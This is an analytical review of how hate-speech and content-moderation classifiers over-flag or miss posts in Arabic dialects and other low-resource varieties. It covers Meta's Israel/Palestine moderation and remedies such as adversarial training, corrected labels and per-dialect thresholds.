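Alzamzami and El Saddik trained one classifier for Levantine Arabic and another for Gulf Arabic, and tested both on Levantine tweets. The training data for both was the same English hate-speech dataset, which covers attacks on women and immigrants, machine-translated into each dialect. The test tweets came from *Let-Mi*, the Levantine dataset on misogyny, and about half of them were hateful.

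| Classifier | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine | 67% | 21% | 46 points |
| Gulf | 38% | 9% | 29 points |

The Gulf classifier missed far more hate, but it also flagged fewer than half as many harmless tweets.

Some of the missed tweets used insults that Gulf speakers either don't use or phrase differently, such as a Levantine idiom about a shoe on one's foot and curses that wish someone buried. Other words mean different things in the two dialects. For example, the word for "my friend" in the Gulf means "my boyfriend" in Lebanon. The study gives no examples of harmless tweets that either classifier flagged.

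Part of the difference comes from where each classifier's scores fall relative to its threshold. If the scores for harmless and hateful tweets follow bell curves of equal width, a Levantine classifier with its threshold raised to flag only 9% of harmless tweets would catch about 46% of the hateful ones. Its lead over the Gulf classifier would then be 8 points instead of 29. A team with a few hundred labelled Levantine tweets could therefore lower the Gulf classifier's threshold to catch much of the hate it misses, though it would also flag more harmless tweets.

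The experiment used one training run for each dialect and had no Gulf test set, so it can't show whether a Levantine classifier would do as badly on Gulf tweets.

Alzamzami and El Saddik then used the classifiers on pandemic tweets from Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. They classified 18% of the tweets from Lebanon and 7% of those from Saudi Arabia as hateful, and concluded that there was more than twice as much hate in Lebanon. But the Levantine classifier had flagged 21% of harmless tweets in the test above. At that rate, it could have flagged 18% of the pandemic tweets from Lebanon even if none were hateful. Its error rate on pandemic tweets may well be lower, since the test tweets were about a more heated subject, but nobody measured it.

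### Egyptian Arabic and an image filter

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied the filters that screen requests to image generators. Its main test compared standard English with five other varieties, including African American, Chicano and Jamaican English. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each request in all five to change the wording but keep the content.

An open-source filter called NSFW-T flagged 16% of harmless requests in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 0.2% of harmless requests in every variety, but it caught only 30% of harmful requests in standard English and 25% in Jamaican English.

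To check whether NSFW-T was just reacting to unusual text, the team added random typos to the standard requests until they were about as far from the originals, on a measure of similarity in meaning, as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point on average, so the dialect wording must have caused most of the increase.

The team ran one Arabic comparison, using only OpenAI's tool.

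| | Modern Standard Arabic | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests detected | 27.71% | 25.23% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.25% |

With Egyptian wording, the tool caught about 55 fewer of roughly 2,200 harmful requests, a drop too large to be chance. It wrongly flagged six of 2,400 harmless requests instead of five. The tool flags so few requests that the test could easily have missed a modest difference in false positives.

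No native speaker checked the translations, and few social media posts resemble a request for a picture. The requests also cover many kinds of harm besides hate, so the result is only indirect evidence about how a social media classifier treats Egyptians.

Kim and colleagues also retrained the same type of model as NSFW-T to test whether missing dialect data was the cause. When they trained it only on standard English, its false positive rate on the other five varieties differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When about 40 of the training requests (1%) were in those varieties, the average difference fell to 0.1 points. This is good evidence that missing data can cause unequal false positive rates. But the harmful requests came from a collection of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the two were easy to tell apart. Forty posts would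 probably help much less with a classifier that has to separate insults from banter.

### The review of Meta's moderation in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians reported that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, and the results were published in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022).

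BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected users and examined individual removals. It also saw internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, including decisions by people and software. It published no figures because the data did not meet its standards for formal disclosure. Meta had no data on how common rule-breaking posts were in either country, so BSR could not say how much content the company should have removed.

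BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Arabic content had more wrongful removals per user. Meta's systems also detected possible violations before anyone reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed much of this to American counter-terrorism law, which shapes Meta's rules, and to Meta having a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. Hebrew had more missed violations, largely because Meta had no classifier for it and had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the preceding weeks.

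A higher rate of wrongful removals per user doesn't necessarily mean that the Arabic classifier was inaccurate. Roughly,

wrongful removals per user = harmless posts per user × share of posts checked × error rate of the check.

Suppose that users in both languages write 100 harmless posts each. A classifier checks every Arabic post and wrongly removes 2%, which is two posts per user. In Hebrew, moderators check only the 5% of posts that someone reports, and wrongly remove 10% of those, which is half a post per user. Arabic speakers lose four times as many posts, although the Hebrew check makes mistakes five times as often. (The numbers are invented.)

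BSR thought dialect probably contributed. In one place it listed higher error rates for Palestinian Arabic as a possible cause that Meta should investigate. In another it called the Arabic classifiers "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and reviewers who didn't know it had probably mislabelled some of the training data. BSR did not measure either effect. It compared Arabic with Hebrew, whereas testing this explanation would require comparing Palestinian Arabic posts with posts in another dialect, such as Egyptian. The Intercept quoted the stronger wording as a finding that the Arabic system didn't work well.

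BSR also found problems unrelated to how software processes dialects. A worker at an outsourcing company added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, apparently because an American government list named the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta's ban on praising designated organisations also affected Palestinians more than others, because Hamas governed Gaza and the policy made no exception for what it did as a government. Most of the wrongful removals BSR found were made under this ban or the policy on incitement to violence, so they are weak evidence about hate-speech classifiers.

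Each removal added a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make later posts less visible. If Meta removed a post by mistake, the strike stayed unless the user appealed. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts. BSR concluded that there was unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users but found no evidence of intentional bias.

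### Meta's response, and the Hebrew classifier

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its response, Meta (2022) committed to carrying out ten and part of four more, said it would study six, and declined one. It added that publishing the response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. Meta also said that it had launched a Hebrew classifier, and that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because classifiers need large amounts of data.

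BSR recommended, among other things, that Meta assess whether a classifier specific to Arabic dialects was feasible and desirable. Meta said it had started experimenting with one, but the software it described would identify a post's dialect so that the right reviewer could see it. A year later, Meta (2023) marked the recommendation complete after deciding to add dialect identification to its systems. It had not announced a hostile-speech classifier trained on Palestinian Arabic, which would address the cause BSR suspected.

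Meta marked the Hebrew classifier complete in the same September 2023 update. Soon after the Hamas attack of October 7, however, it admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked data, according to an article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Lower thresholds after October 7, 2023

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) that hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram after the attack, and Meta's managers made the automatic filters stricter. The comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there. By the newspaper's account, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relays it, the filters normally had to be 80% confident that a comment was hostile speech before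 hiding it, but Meta lowered this threshold to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

If the scores are well calibrated, about three in four comments that score just above 25% are harmless, compared with one in five just above 80%. A comment that scores 50% would stay visible if someone in Cairo posted it but disappear if someone in Gaza did. These settings are certain to produce a difference in false positives, whether or not the classifier understands Palestinian Arabic, but nobody has published the size of that difference.

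A surge in hate can justify lowering the threshold somewhat, because a classifier calibrated in calmer times will underestimate how likely a comment is to be hateful. A score of 80% means odds of four to one that a comment is hateful, and a score of 25% means odds of one to three, a twelfth as high. So if hateful and harmless comments still looked the same as before, hateful comments would have to become twelve times as common, relative to harmless ones, for Meta to be as sure at 25% as it had been at 80%. With a smaller surge, Meta was accepting more mistakes in exchange for hiding more hate. It has not published figures that would show whether the surge was that large.

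According to the Oversight Board, Meta also lowered thresholds more widely, for classifiers that detect hate speech, incitement, bullying and graphic violence in all languages, for content from Israel and Gaza. The effect was still uneven, because a lower threshold changes nothing where no classifier is running, as with Hebrew comments on Instagram. PBS reported the Board's warning that the change made wrongful removals more likely. In December 2023 the Board overturned Meta's original decisions to remove two videos of the war, which Meta had by then restored with warning screens.

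To limit the damage, Meta withheld the strikes that would normally follow when it automatically removed posts that matched a bank of known violations. It described the lower thresholds as temporary, but according to the Oversight Board, it had not returned them to their earlier levels as of December 11, 2023. Meta doesn't mention the thresholds in its later updates on the BSR recommendations.

Advocacy groups collected many complaints from this period. Human Rights Watch (2023) documented a pattern of wrongful removals of peaceful posts in support of Palestine and blamed Meta's policies and its heavy reliance on automated tools, among other causes. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine*, published two years after the BSR review, said that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine while inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant". Such collections can establish that serious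 mistakes happened, but not how often, because they don't include the harmless posts that stayed up.

### Dialect routing and the change of January 2025

The main change for dialect speakers came in November 2024, when Meta launched a system that detects an Arabic post's dialect and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors. Its internal assessment, based on two years of data, had concluded that dialect routing would make moderation of the most serious content more precise. Meta has not published the assessment or any error rates from before and after the launch.

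Changes to Meta's rules may matter as much as improvements in how classifiers handle dialects. Meta (2024) replaced its ban on "praise" of designated organisations with a narrower one on "glorification", after feedback that the old definition was too broad. It also allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. These changes should spare some Palestinian political posts that would have been removed under the old rules even if a classifier had processed the dialect correctly.

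By June 2025, Meta counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it already followed before the review. It dropped the recommendation to track how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, saying it lacked the resources. Without that information, Meta can't show whether its classifiers miss more hate against one group than another. It says it continually checks the accuracy of its decisions in Arabic, but it has not published the results for any dialect.

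Meta announced higher thresholds in January 2025, after lowering them in October 2023. Palestinians should therefore lose fewer harmless posts, though their share of the remaining mistakes could grow if their harmless posts tend to score higher than other people's. Meta also now relies on users' reports for less severe violations, so readers may report posts about the conflict because they disagree with them. Nobody has measured these effects, and Meta's final update on the BSR recommendations, which covers the year to June 2025, doesn't discuss the January change.

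Dialect routing helps only when a person reviews the post, and Meta is shifting most of its reviewing to AI. Unless the AI systems also handle Palestinian or Moroccan Arabic well, the November 2024 improvement will apply to a shrinking share of decisions.

### Why users' reports can't give an error rate

Elswah and colleagues' survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and covered all social media platforms, not only Meta's. In the survey, 41% of respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, and the table breaks this group down by language. The group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

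| Language group | Respondents | Had content removed or restricted | Main reason they gave | Posts per user that would produce this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | To silence my opinion | 860 |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | Political reasons | 550 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | Political reasons | 540 |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22% | I broke the rules | 250 |

The Tamil share is more than twice the Kiswahili share, too large a difference to be chance. But people who post more have more chances to lose a post. If platforms wrongly remove a share *q* of harmless posts, someone who has written *n* of them will have lost at least one with probability

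1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The last column uses an invented value of 0.1% for *q* in every group. With error rates equal at that value, Tamil users would need to have posted about 3.4 times as much as Kiswahili users to produce the whole difference. The survey doesn't report how much each person posted.

The reasons people gave don't show which removals were mistakes. Users who say a platform removed a post to silence them may have broken a rule without knowing it, and some who admit breaking a rule may not have. People who feel wronged may also be more willing to answer a survey about moderation.

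We can't tell from the Maghrebi Arabic answers whether classifiers misread Moroccan, Algerian or Tunisian Arabic. Interviewees said that content about the Gaza war was often removed, which could be due to lower thresholds or the rules on designated organisations. Separating these causes would take an audit of both removed posts and posts left up. Meta could sample both from its own records, but outside researchers can't, because they never see the removed posts.

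## Ways to reduce over-flagging, and what they cost

Outside researchers can't test remedies on a platform's own classifiers, so they mostly use public data, especially the 2017 and 2018 collections of English tweets. As a result, they have measured how remedies affect speakers of African American English several times, but hardly ever for speakers of other dialects.

### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

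A classifier that treats a dialect as a sign of abuse might stop doing so if its input didn't reveal the dialect. Xia and colleagues tried to achieve this with adversarial training, which trains two models against each other. An encoder turns each tweet into a vector. A classifier uses the vector to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and a second model, the adversary, uses it to predict whether the tweet is in African American English.

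They began by training the encoder and classifier in the usual way, then alternated between two steps. In one, the adversary learned to guess the dialect. In the other, they adjusted the encoder and classifier to reduce

α × (classifier's error) + (1 − α) × (adversary's distance from a 50:50 guess).

The second term pushes the encoder to leave out information that reveals the dialect. The weight α was hard to set because accuracy fell sharply when α was too high or too close to zero. The final value was 0.05.

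The table shows how often the classifier wrongly called tweets in African American English offensive or abusive. The 20,000 extra tweets have no labels, so the team assumed all of them were harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 dataset | From the same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 2018 dataset | 20,000 extra tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
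| 2017 dataset | From the same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 2017 dataset | 20,000 extra tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the 2018 dataset, adversarial training removed about one wrong flag in seven and lowered overall accuracy only from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the 2017 dataset, the share of harmless dialect tweets wrongly flagged rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7%. Xia and colleagues attribute this result to the 2017 data, whose test set had only 49 harmless tweets in the dialect. The increase may therefore be chance, but there was no improvement on the 20,000 extra tweets either.

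Even where it worked, the method removed only some of the information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, and longer training drastically reduced the classifier's own accuracy. Xia and colleagues give no false positive rates for white-aligned tweets, so we can't tell how much the gap between the two groups narrowed.

Hiding the dialect also has a drawback in principle, because recognising a friendly use of a rude word requires knowing the dialect. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) instead trained a model to recognise the dialect as a second task, in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*. They report that this also made detection fairer for African American English.

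### Does the improvement survive further training?

A team working on a low-resource language usually fine-tunes an existing model on a few thousand local posts. Such teams would benefit if someone else could reduce the model's bias once, before they started.

Jin and colleagues tested this by applying adversarial training to an encoder on the 2018 dataset, then training it further on the 2017 dataset without trying to reduce bias. They also used tweets in African American English that they presumed harmless.

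| Training | Presumed-harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|
| 2017 dataset only | 21.2% |
| 2017 dataset only, with adversarial training | 22.5% |
| 2018 dataset, then 2017 dataset | 21.0% |
| 2018 dataset with adversarial training, then 2017 dataset | 18.8% |

Part of the effect remained, and overall accuracy stayed at about 91%. This result was better than when the team applied adversarial training directly to the 2017 data, which again did not help. A much cruder method did almost as well. Before the second round of training, the team erased the model's stored vectors for words that speakers of the dialect often use, and the rate was 19.0%.

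The benefit was less clear when the first round of training was also designed to reduce bias against the names of groups. These models flagged between 18.6% and 20.0% of the presumed-harmless tweets, compared with about 19% for models given the same two rounds of training without any bias reduction.

Both datasets are in English, and both tests concern African American English. Training a model to ignore that dialect would not obviously make it fairer to Pidgin speakers in Kano, so a Nigerian team would still have to measure its own classifier's false positives.

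### Correcting the labels

Later work suggests that fixing the labels reduces over-flagging more than changing the training method does. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several approaches on the 2018 dataset, counting both hateful and abusive tweets as toxic.

One approach is to train the classifier alongside a simple model whose only input is the tweet's estimated dialect. The simple model accounts for whatever the dialect can predict, which encourages the classifier to rely on other features, and is discarded after training. Another approach is to keep only the one-third of training tweets that are hardest for a model to classify.

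Zhou and colleagues' own method corrected labels automatically. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite tweets in the dialect that were labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewrite harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. In one example, a tweet that used an expletive to mean "like" became "Retweet if you like this!" They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets and agreed with 84% of the 50 changes they checked by hand.

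The last two columns below come from 12,000 tweets by people who stated their race in a survey. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the columns show how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets, not how often they were wrong.

| Approach | F1 | Harmless tweets in the dialect flagged | Black users' tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
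| Dialect-only model alongside | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting labels removed about a quarter of the wrong flags on the dialect and lowered F1 by 0.7 points. Some of that drop may not be real, because the test labels probably contain the same mistakes that were corrected in the training data. The classifier still flagged Black users' tweets 1.5 times as often as white users' tweets. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives without lowering F1, but the ratio between the two groups rose slightly, from 1.7 to 1.8.

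Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because it had probably seen little African American English. They recommend having speakers of the dialect label the tweets. At 100 tweets an hour, the speed that Tonneau and colleagues assume for moderators, three people would need about 250 hours in total to each recheck all 8,260 tweets. A small project could afford that if it can find the speakers. Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, likewise found that whether simple techniques work depends largely on how the training set was built.

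There is less evidence for code-mixed text. In *Hindi-English Hate Speech Detection*, Chopra, Sawhney and colleagues (2020) looked for words whose vectors lay close together. Three students picked out the pairs that linked a caste, gender or religion to a trait such as "terrorism", and the vectors were then adjusted to weaken those links. F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.64 on the 2018 Hindi-English tweets and from 0.70 to 0.77 on another set. Chopra and colleagues give examples of harmless tweets that the model stopped flagging, but no false positive rates. The method addresses words for groups, not dialects, and they say it is hard to reuse elsewhere because it relies on manual work and depends on one language.

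Their best model also used records of who follows and retweets whom, which raised F1 on the 2018 tweets to 0.73. These records could count against a harmless user whose friends post hate speech.

### Keeping annotators' disagreements

A corrected label still records only one judgement, which is a problem when annotators from different regions read a word differently. An expert interviewed by Shahid and colleagues complained that current training methods flatten such differences, giving the example of *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another.

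A team can instead train the classifier on the share of annotators who chose a label. If *q* is the share who called a post hateful and *s* is the classifier's score, training reduces

−[*q* log *s* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*)],

which is lowest when *s* equals *q*. Suppose two annotators from Lagos read "Thank you, aboki" as an attack and one from Kano reads it as a greeting. Majority voting trains the classifier to score the post near 1. Training on shares aims for 0.67, so a platform with a threshold of 0.70 would leave the post up.

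Training on the share of annotators who labelled a post hateful takes little extra work if the team has kept the individual labels, as AfriHate's did, but it helps only where annotators disagreed. Three annotators from Lagos who all misread a post as hateful would still give it a score of 1. The method would also lower the scores of hateful posts that some annotators failed to recognise. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation doesn't capture how differently communities feel about slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use. No one seems to have measured whether training on shares would reduce false positives for any particular dialect.

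### Adding ordinary posts in the dialect

Xia and colleagues' failure on the 2017 dataset suggests that the main thing missing is harmless examples. In one experiment, adding harmless Wikipedia passages narrowed the gap in false positives between group names. In another, adding a few dozen harmless requests in other varieties of English almost closed the gap between dialects in an image filter. Neither experiment used social media posts in a low-resource dialect, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

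Adding more data of the usual kind is much less promising. Halevy, Harris and colleagues pooled four datasets into about 134,000 tweets for *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021). Annotators had labelled 94% of the tweets in African American English as toxic. A standard classifier trained on the pool flagged 30% of the dialect's harmless tweets, compared with 23% for one trained and tested on the 2018 dataset alone. The test sets differed and contained few harmless tweets in the dialect, so the increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

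Ordinary posts can take little work to label. If 0.16% of posts are hateful, as in the Nigerian random sample, a team that added 2,000 random posts and labelled them all "not hateful" would mislabel about three. Labelling them all "neutral" would be less safe, since about 1.6% of the Nigerian tweets were offensive, or 32 in 2,000.

The difficult part is getting the posts and identifying their dialect. The team must also check that the classifier hasn't learned to treat the dialect itself as a sign that a post is harmless, which would leave hate speech in that dialect online.

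### A separate threshold for each dialect

A platform that can't retrain its classifier can still change the score at which it flags a post. In the earlier example with two dialects, harmless posts in dialect B score 0.5 higher on average than those in dialect A. A shared threshold of 2 flags 6.7% of B's harmless posts and 2.3% of A's. Raising B's threshold to 2.5 cuts B's rate to 2.3%, the same as A's.

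The effect on recall depends on how B's hateful posts score. If they also average 0.5 higher than A's, at 3.5, the platform still catches 84% of them, the same share as in A. But if they average 2.5 because the classifier handles the dialect poorly, recall falls from 69% to 50%.

Suppose users write 100,000 posts in B, of which 200 are hateful. In the second case, the higher threshold would flag about 4,400 fewer harmless posts but miss about 38 more hateful ones. Some people would accept that trade-off for insults but not for threats against a minority during an election.

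Equal precision may require separate thresholds too. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that even if a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of hate in every group, a single threshold can't always give every group the same precision. For example, if most of one dialect's flagged posts score just above the threshold and most of another's score near 1, precision will be lower for the first dialect.

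These results come from arithmetic and theory. Published tests of dialect-specific thresholds on real hate-speech data are hard to find. A company could run such a test quickly, though it would need enough labelled posts in each dialect to set the threshold accurately. If a threshold flags eight of 340 harmless posts, the measured false positive rate is 2.4%, but the true rate could easily be between 1% and 4.5%.

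Separate thresholds can also be used against a group. Meta lowered its threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories, which made those comments more likely to be flagged.

### Identifying the dialect, and the privacy cost

Adversarial training and corrected labels require dialect estimates only for the training data. Separate thresholds require one for every post the platform scores.

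Mistakes in those estimates reduce the benefit. If software recognises only 70% of dialect B's posts, the other 30% keep the old threshold, and B's false positive rate falls to 3.6% instead of 2.3%. Short and code-mixed posts are probably the hardest to recognise, so their authors would benefit least. More hate also gets through when the software mistakes a post in dialect A for one in B, because the higher threshold catches only 69% of A's hateful posts instead of 84%.

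Halevy and colleagues saw this second kind of mistake. In their system, a general classifier screens every tweet. If it flags one, the 2016 dialect model checks whether the tweet is in African American English, and if so, a classifier adapted to the dialect makes the final decision. The dialect model wrongly identified a tweet viciously attacking Haitians as African American English, and the adapted classifier cleared it.

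The system reduced false positives on the dialect in the 2018 dataset from 22.9% to 18.3%, with no loss of overall accuracy. But the test set had only about 17 harmless tweets in the dialect, so wrong flags fell from an average of 3.9 to 3.1 over ten training runs. When the team examined 17 of the system's apparent errors, they attributed 6 to mistakes in the original labels, so such tests may understate how well a remedy works.

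The system also checks dialect only for flagged tweets, which is better for privacy than checking everyone's. Dialect can reveal a person's ethnicity or home region. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that detecting dialect can amount to detecting race. Instead of automatic guesses, it prefers dialect labels from people or measures of bias that need no dialect labels. During a conflict, a stored record of who writes like a northerner could be dangerous if a government or armed group obtained it. A platform could reduce this risk by using the estimate once and then deleting it.

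Telling a language model which dialect a text is in may increase its bias, even though American annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect became less likely to think it could offend someone. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that calling people dialect speakers increased the models' bias more than showing them text in the dialect did. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that labels sometimes worsened bias when models rated the traits of people who wrote tweets in African American English. Neither study tested hate-speech detection, but a platform that plans to put dialect labels in a prompt should first check how they affect false positives.

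### Sending uncertain posts to people who know the dialect

Human review can widen the gap between dialects even if the reviewers are fair. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) tested this on the 2017 dataset with a simulated reviewer who labeled at least 90% of tweets correctly in either dialect. The system sent a tweet to the reviewer when it predicted that the reviewer would be more reliable than the classifier.

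The classifier alone had a false positive rate 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the reviewer alone and 44.9 points for the two together.

A likely reason is that the classifier was often confident but wrong about the dialect. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
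| Harmless posts | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged with high confidence | 2 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged with low confidence | 20 | 5 |
| Still flagged after people review the low-confidence ones | 4 | 40.5 |

The reviewers correct 90% of the 25 mistakes they see, but 20 of those mistakes are in dialect A. The gap between the dialects therefore grows from 23 points to 36.5, although neither dialect is worse off. To prevent this, reviewers would also have to see some of the confident flags in dialect B, which again requires identifying the dialect.

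A platform must also choose the right reviewer. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, simulated 20 reviewers, 15 of whom were less accurate on African American English tweets and 5 on other tweets. A randomly chosen committee of five correctly judged 85% of the African American English tweets. Choosing at random only among reviewers who were better at the tweet's dialect raised this to 93%. The team's system learned which reviewers to trust for which tweets, and its best version correctly judged 97% to 98% of tweets in both groups.

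A system that flagged every tweet in the dialect would also score about 97%, because annotators had labelled about that share as hateful or offensive. The simulated reviewers also made mistakes independently, which makes a committee look more accurate than it would be if its members shared mistakes. Five people who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority decision 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but if they all misread the same word, the committee is no better than one of them. Keswani and colleagues report that their system also beat the alternatives on labels from real crowdworkers.

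The system relied heavily on people, giving the classifier only about 5% of the weight in an average decision. A platform with as many posts as Nigerian Twitter could not rely on people that heavily.

Platforms have trouble matching posts to reviewers who understand them. A practitioner at one company told Shahid and colleagues that the company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand, and that its attempts to send posts to the right people often failed because language-identification tools were poor. Meta now routes Arabic posts by dialect but has published no error rates from before and after the change.

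Moderators who know the dialect can still judge posts unfairly. Shahid and colleagues cite a study of the Tigray conflict in Ethiopia that found moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced how ethnic hate speech was labelled, while those from minorities had little say.

### The objection that data alone won't fix it

Shahid and colleagues think a shortage of data is not the main cause of these problems. They interviewed 22 experts, of whom 12 were affiliated with academia, including some students, and 4 worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

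The experts' first complaint was about access. Platforms have closed off posts that local researchers need, as Twitter did when it ended free access. Researchers in Kenya and Tanzania also struggled to get the specialised chips that large models require, and some relied on contacts in the United States for them.

Their second complaint was that the tools suit English. In Quechua, one word can carry a whole clause. *Rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") combines *rima* ("speak"), *nqa* (the future) and *kuma* (emphasis). A tokenizer that splits words by how often their pieces occur may split it in the wrong places. A Quechua linguist said a tokenizer based on grammar significantly improved results, though the paper gives no figures. Tamil researchers described a tool for reducing words to their roots that turned a word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, into "sprout", so the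 classifier missed it.

Such tools can cause over-flagging too. An interviewee at Meta said that models trained on Western news learn to associate "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") with terrorism, although people use the phrase to express everyday joy and sorrow.

The third complaint was about money. A former Meta employee said its safety team prioritized the United States because most of the company's revenue came from Western markets. Small companies said large ones wanted their tools and datasets only for free, and the Quechua linguist said Google had suggested working with the company as a volunteer.

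Local data has produced measured gains. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets was far better at finding hate in random Nigerian tweets than one trained on American posts, although local data gave no advantage in a later sample. By contrast, the interviews include no comparison of error rates with and without better tools or funding. The 22 interviewees were recruited partly through one another's recommendations, so they may share similar views.

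The objection still stands despite this reply, because the Nigerian team could collect 2.2 billion tweets only while Twitter still allowed it. The data helped once the team had it, and the interviews help to explain why teams working on Tamil or Quechua often lack data. The claim about tokenizers is separate. Researchers could test it by training two classifiers on the same Quechua posts, changing only the tokenizer, and counting how many posts each one wrongly flags and how many hateful posts it misses.

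The interviewees urged companies to prioritize high recall to catch more hate, but this would also produce more wrong flags unless the classifier improved. Shahid and colleagues want regulators to make companies publish precision and recall for low-resource languages. Neither measures the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags, so regulators would also need to ask for the false positive rate for each dialect.
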